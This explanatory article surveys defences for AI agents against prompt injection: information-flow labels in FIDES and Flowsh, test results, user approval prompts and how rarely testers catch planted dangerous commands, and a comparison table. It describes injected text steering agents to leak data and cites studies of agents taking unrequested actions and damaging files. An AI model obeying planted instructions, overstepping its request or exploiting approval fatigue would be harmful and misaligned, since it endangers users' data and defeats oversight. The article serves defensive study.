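*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft defence built mainly on rules about data. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several pieces of data gets the strictest combination of their labels. For example, if Dana, Priya and an accountant may read one email, and Dana, Priya and the landlord may read another, only Dana and Priya may receive a summary of both.

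Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against two rules, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out clearly:

- An action with consequences, such as deleting a file, may go ahead only if untrusted data played no part in the decision to take it.
- A call that sends data out may go ahead if it meets that condition or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

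The forwarding attack on Dana fails the check on both counts, because a stranger's text prompted the call and the recipient isn't entitled to read the thread. The check works even though the address is valid, but only if someone has labelled the data correctly.

In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. However, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is the same behaviour that attackers try to exploit.

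An agent can ask the user instead of failing such tasks. Flowsh, the newest system in this line of work, applies the labels to a shell tool. It runs each command in isolation and tracks which files and websites the command reads. It holds back file changes until it has checked them, and blocks network requests that would break a rule. Effects that satisfy the rules go ahead automatically, and the user decides on the rest.

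Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each, and on 19 attacks. They made the worst-case assumption that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | Approval requests per completed task | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions or approvals | 94.1% | 0 | 51 of 51 |
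| Approval for every call that might be unsafe | 96.1% | 6.7 | 0 of 50 |
| Flowsh with approvals | 88.2% | 1.2 | 0 of 45 |
| Flowsh without approvals | 58.8% | 0 | 0 of 40 |

Without approvals, Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 runs that needed both private data and untrusted text, but all 24 of the others. Private data and untrusted text are two of the three capabilities in Willison's lethal trifecta, so Flowsh was strictest on the riskiest runs. With approvals, the office tasks took 25% more time and used 55% more tokens than they did without restrictions.

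The zeros in the rows with approvals depend on an ideal approver, who refused every attack and accepted everything else. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether Flowsh's information helps real users decide correctly.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Kim and colleagues cite. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

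A test with a planted danger is more informative. According to Hyrax, a vendor's blog, Anthropic ran one by replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, without telling the testers what it was measuring. The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison because it offers automated checking in its own products. But even if the testers' reported rate were far too low, they would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

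People may overestimate how carefully they read permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 47.7% believed they read them carefully.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

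The group with standing rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points below the group that approved each action. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. Those 148 were about 60% of the unrequested actions in their group, which implies that people who were asked about every action still let roughly 40% through. Some participants may have been happy with the extra actions, since an unrequested action in a simulation isn't necessarily harmful.

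The wording of approval prompts is also a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 cases, some of them among those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

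People who turn off approval prompts may still pay attention to what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting helps with slow mistakes, but an attack that takes one call may finish before anyone can stop it.

Asking users for permission less often should help. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Its Plan Mode asks users to approve a whole plan at once, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, users approve a plan before the agent reads any hostile text it may encounter while carrying it out, so their approval protects them only if a system such as CaMeL keeps the agent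 to the plan.

Kolluri and colleagues let the agent ask the user to vouch for an untrusted email once, so that the user does not have to approve each of ten actions that follow from it. With one model, this and better planning nearly halved the number of approvals needed compared with FIDES. But if the email contains a hidden instruction, vouching for it removes the protection from everything the agent does with it.

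However few the prompts, the model must not be able to answer them itself, which is why Zapier put its confirmation outside the chat.

### What each defence removes and what it costs

| Defence | Removes | Only makes rarer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed parameters | Extra fields and values of the wrong form | Harmful values of the right form | Development time and less flexible tools |
| Allowed list | Requests to destinations not on the list | Theft through permitted destinations | Upkeep and blocked legitimate requests |
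| Narrow credentials and checks of the user's rights | Access beyond what the credential or user is allowed | Misuse of access the task needs | More credentials to manage and errors when a task needs more access |
| SpellSmith | Nothing completely | Harmful calls written by the model | Longer descriptions, an extra model turn and an unknown effect on normal tasks |
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | Tool calls added by planted text, if the software tracks data correctly | Harm through calls already in the plan, if policies cover them | Fewer tasks completed, especially with weaker models |
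| FIDES and Flowsh | Actions and data transfers that break the rules, if the labels are correct | Harmful mistakes by the model itself | Labelling, extra time and either approvals or failed tasks |
| User approval | Nothing completely | Harmful actions that the user notices | Attention, which declines as prompts accumulate |

Typed parameters, narrow credentials and checks on the user's permissions should come first, because they also work when the request doesn't come from the agent. CaMeL, FIDES and SpellSmith act on the agent's side, so they do nothing against an attacker who sends requests straight to an MCP server or uses a stolen token, as in the Drift thefts. Against a stolen token, limits on what it can access, how long it lasts and who can use it matter more.

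Tracking where data came from is worth the effort for agents that combine private data with text from strangers, because even a permitted request can do harm in those agents. User approval works best for the few remaining actions, if the prompt shows what the action will actually do.
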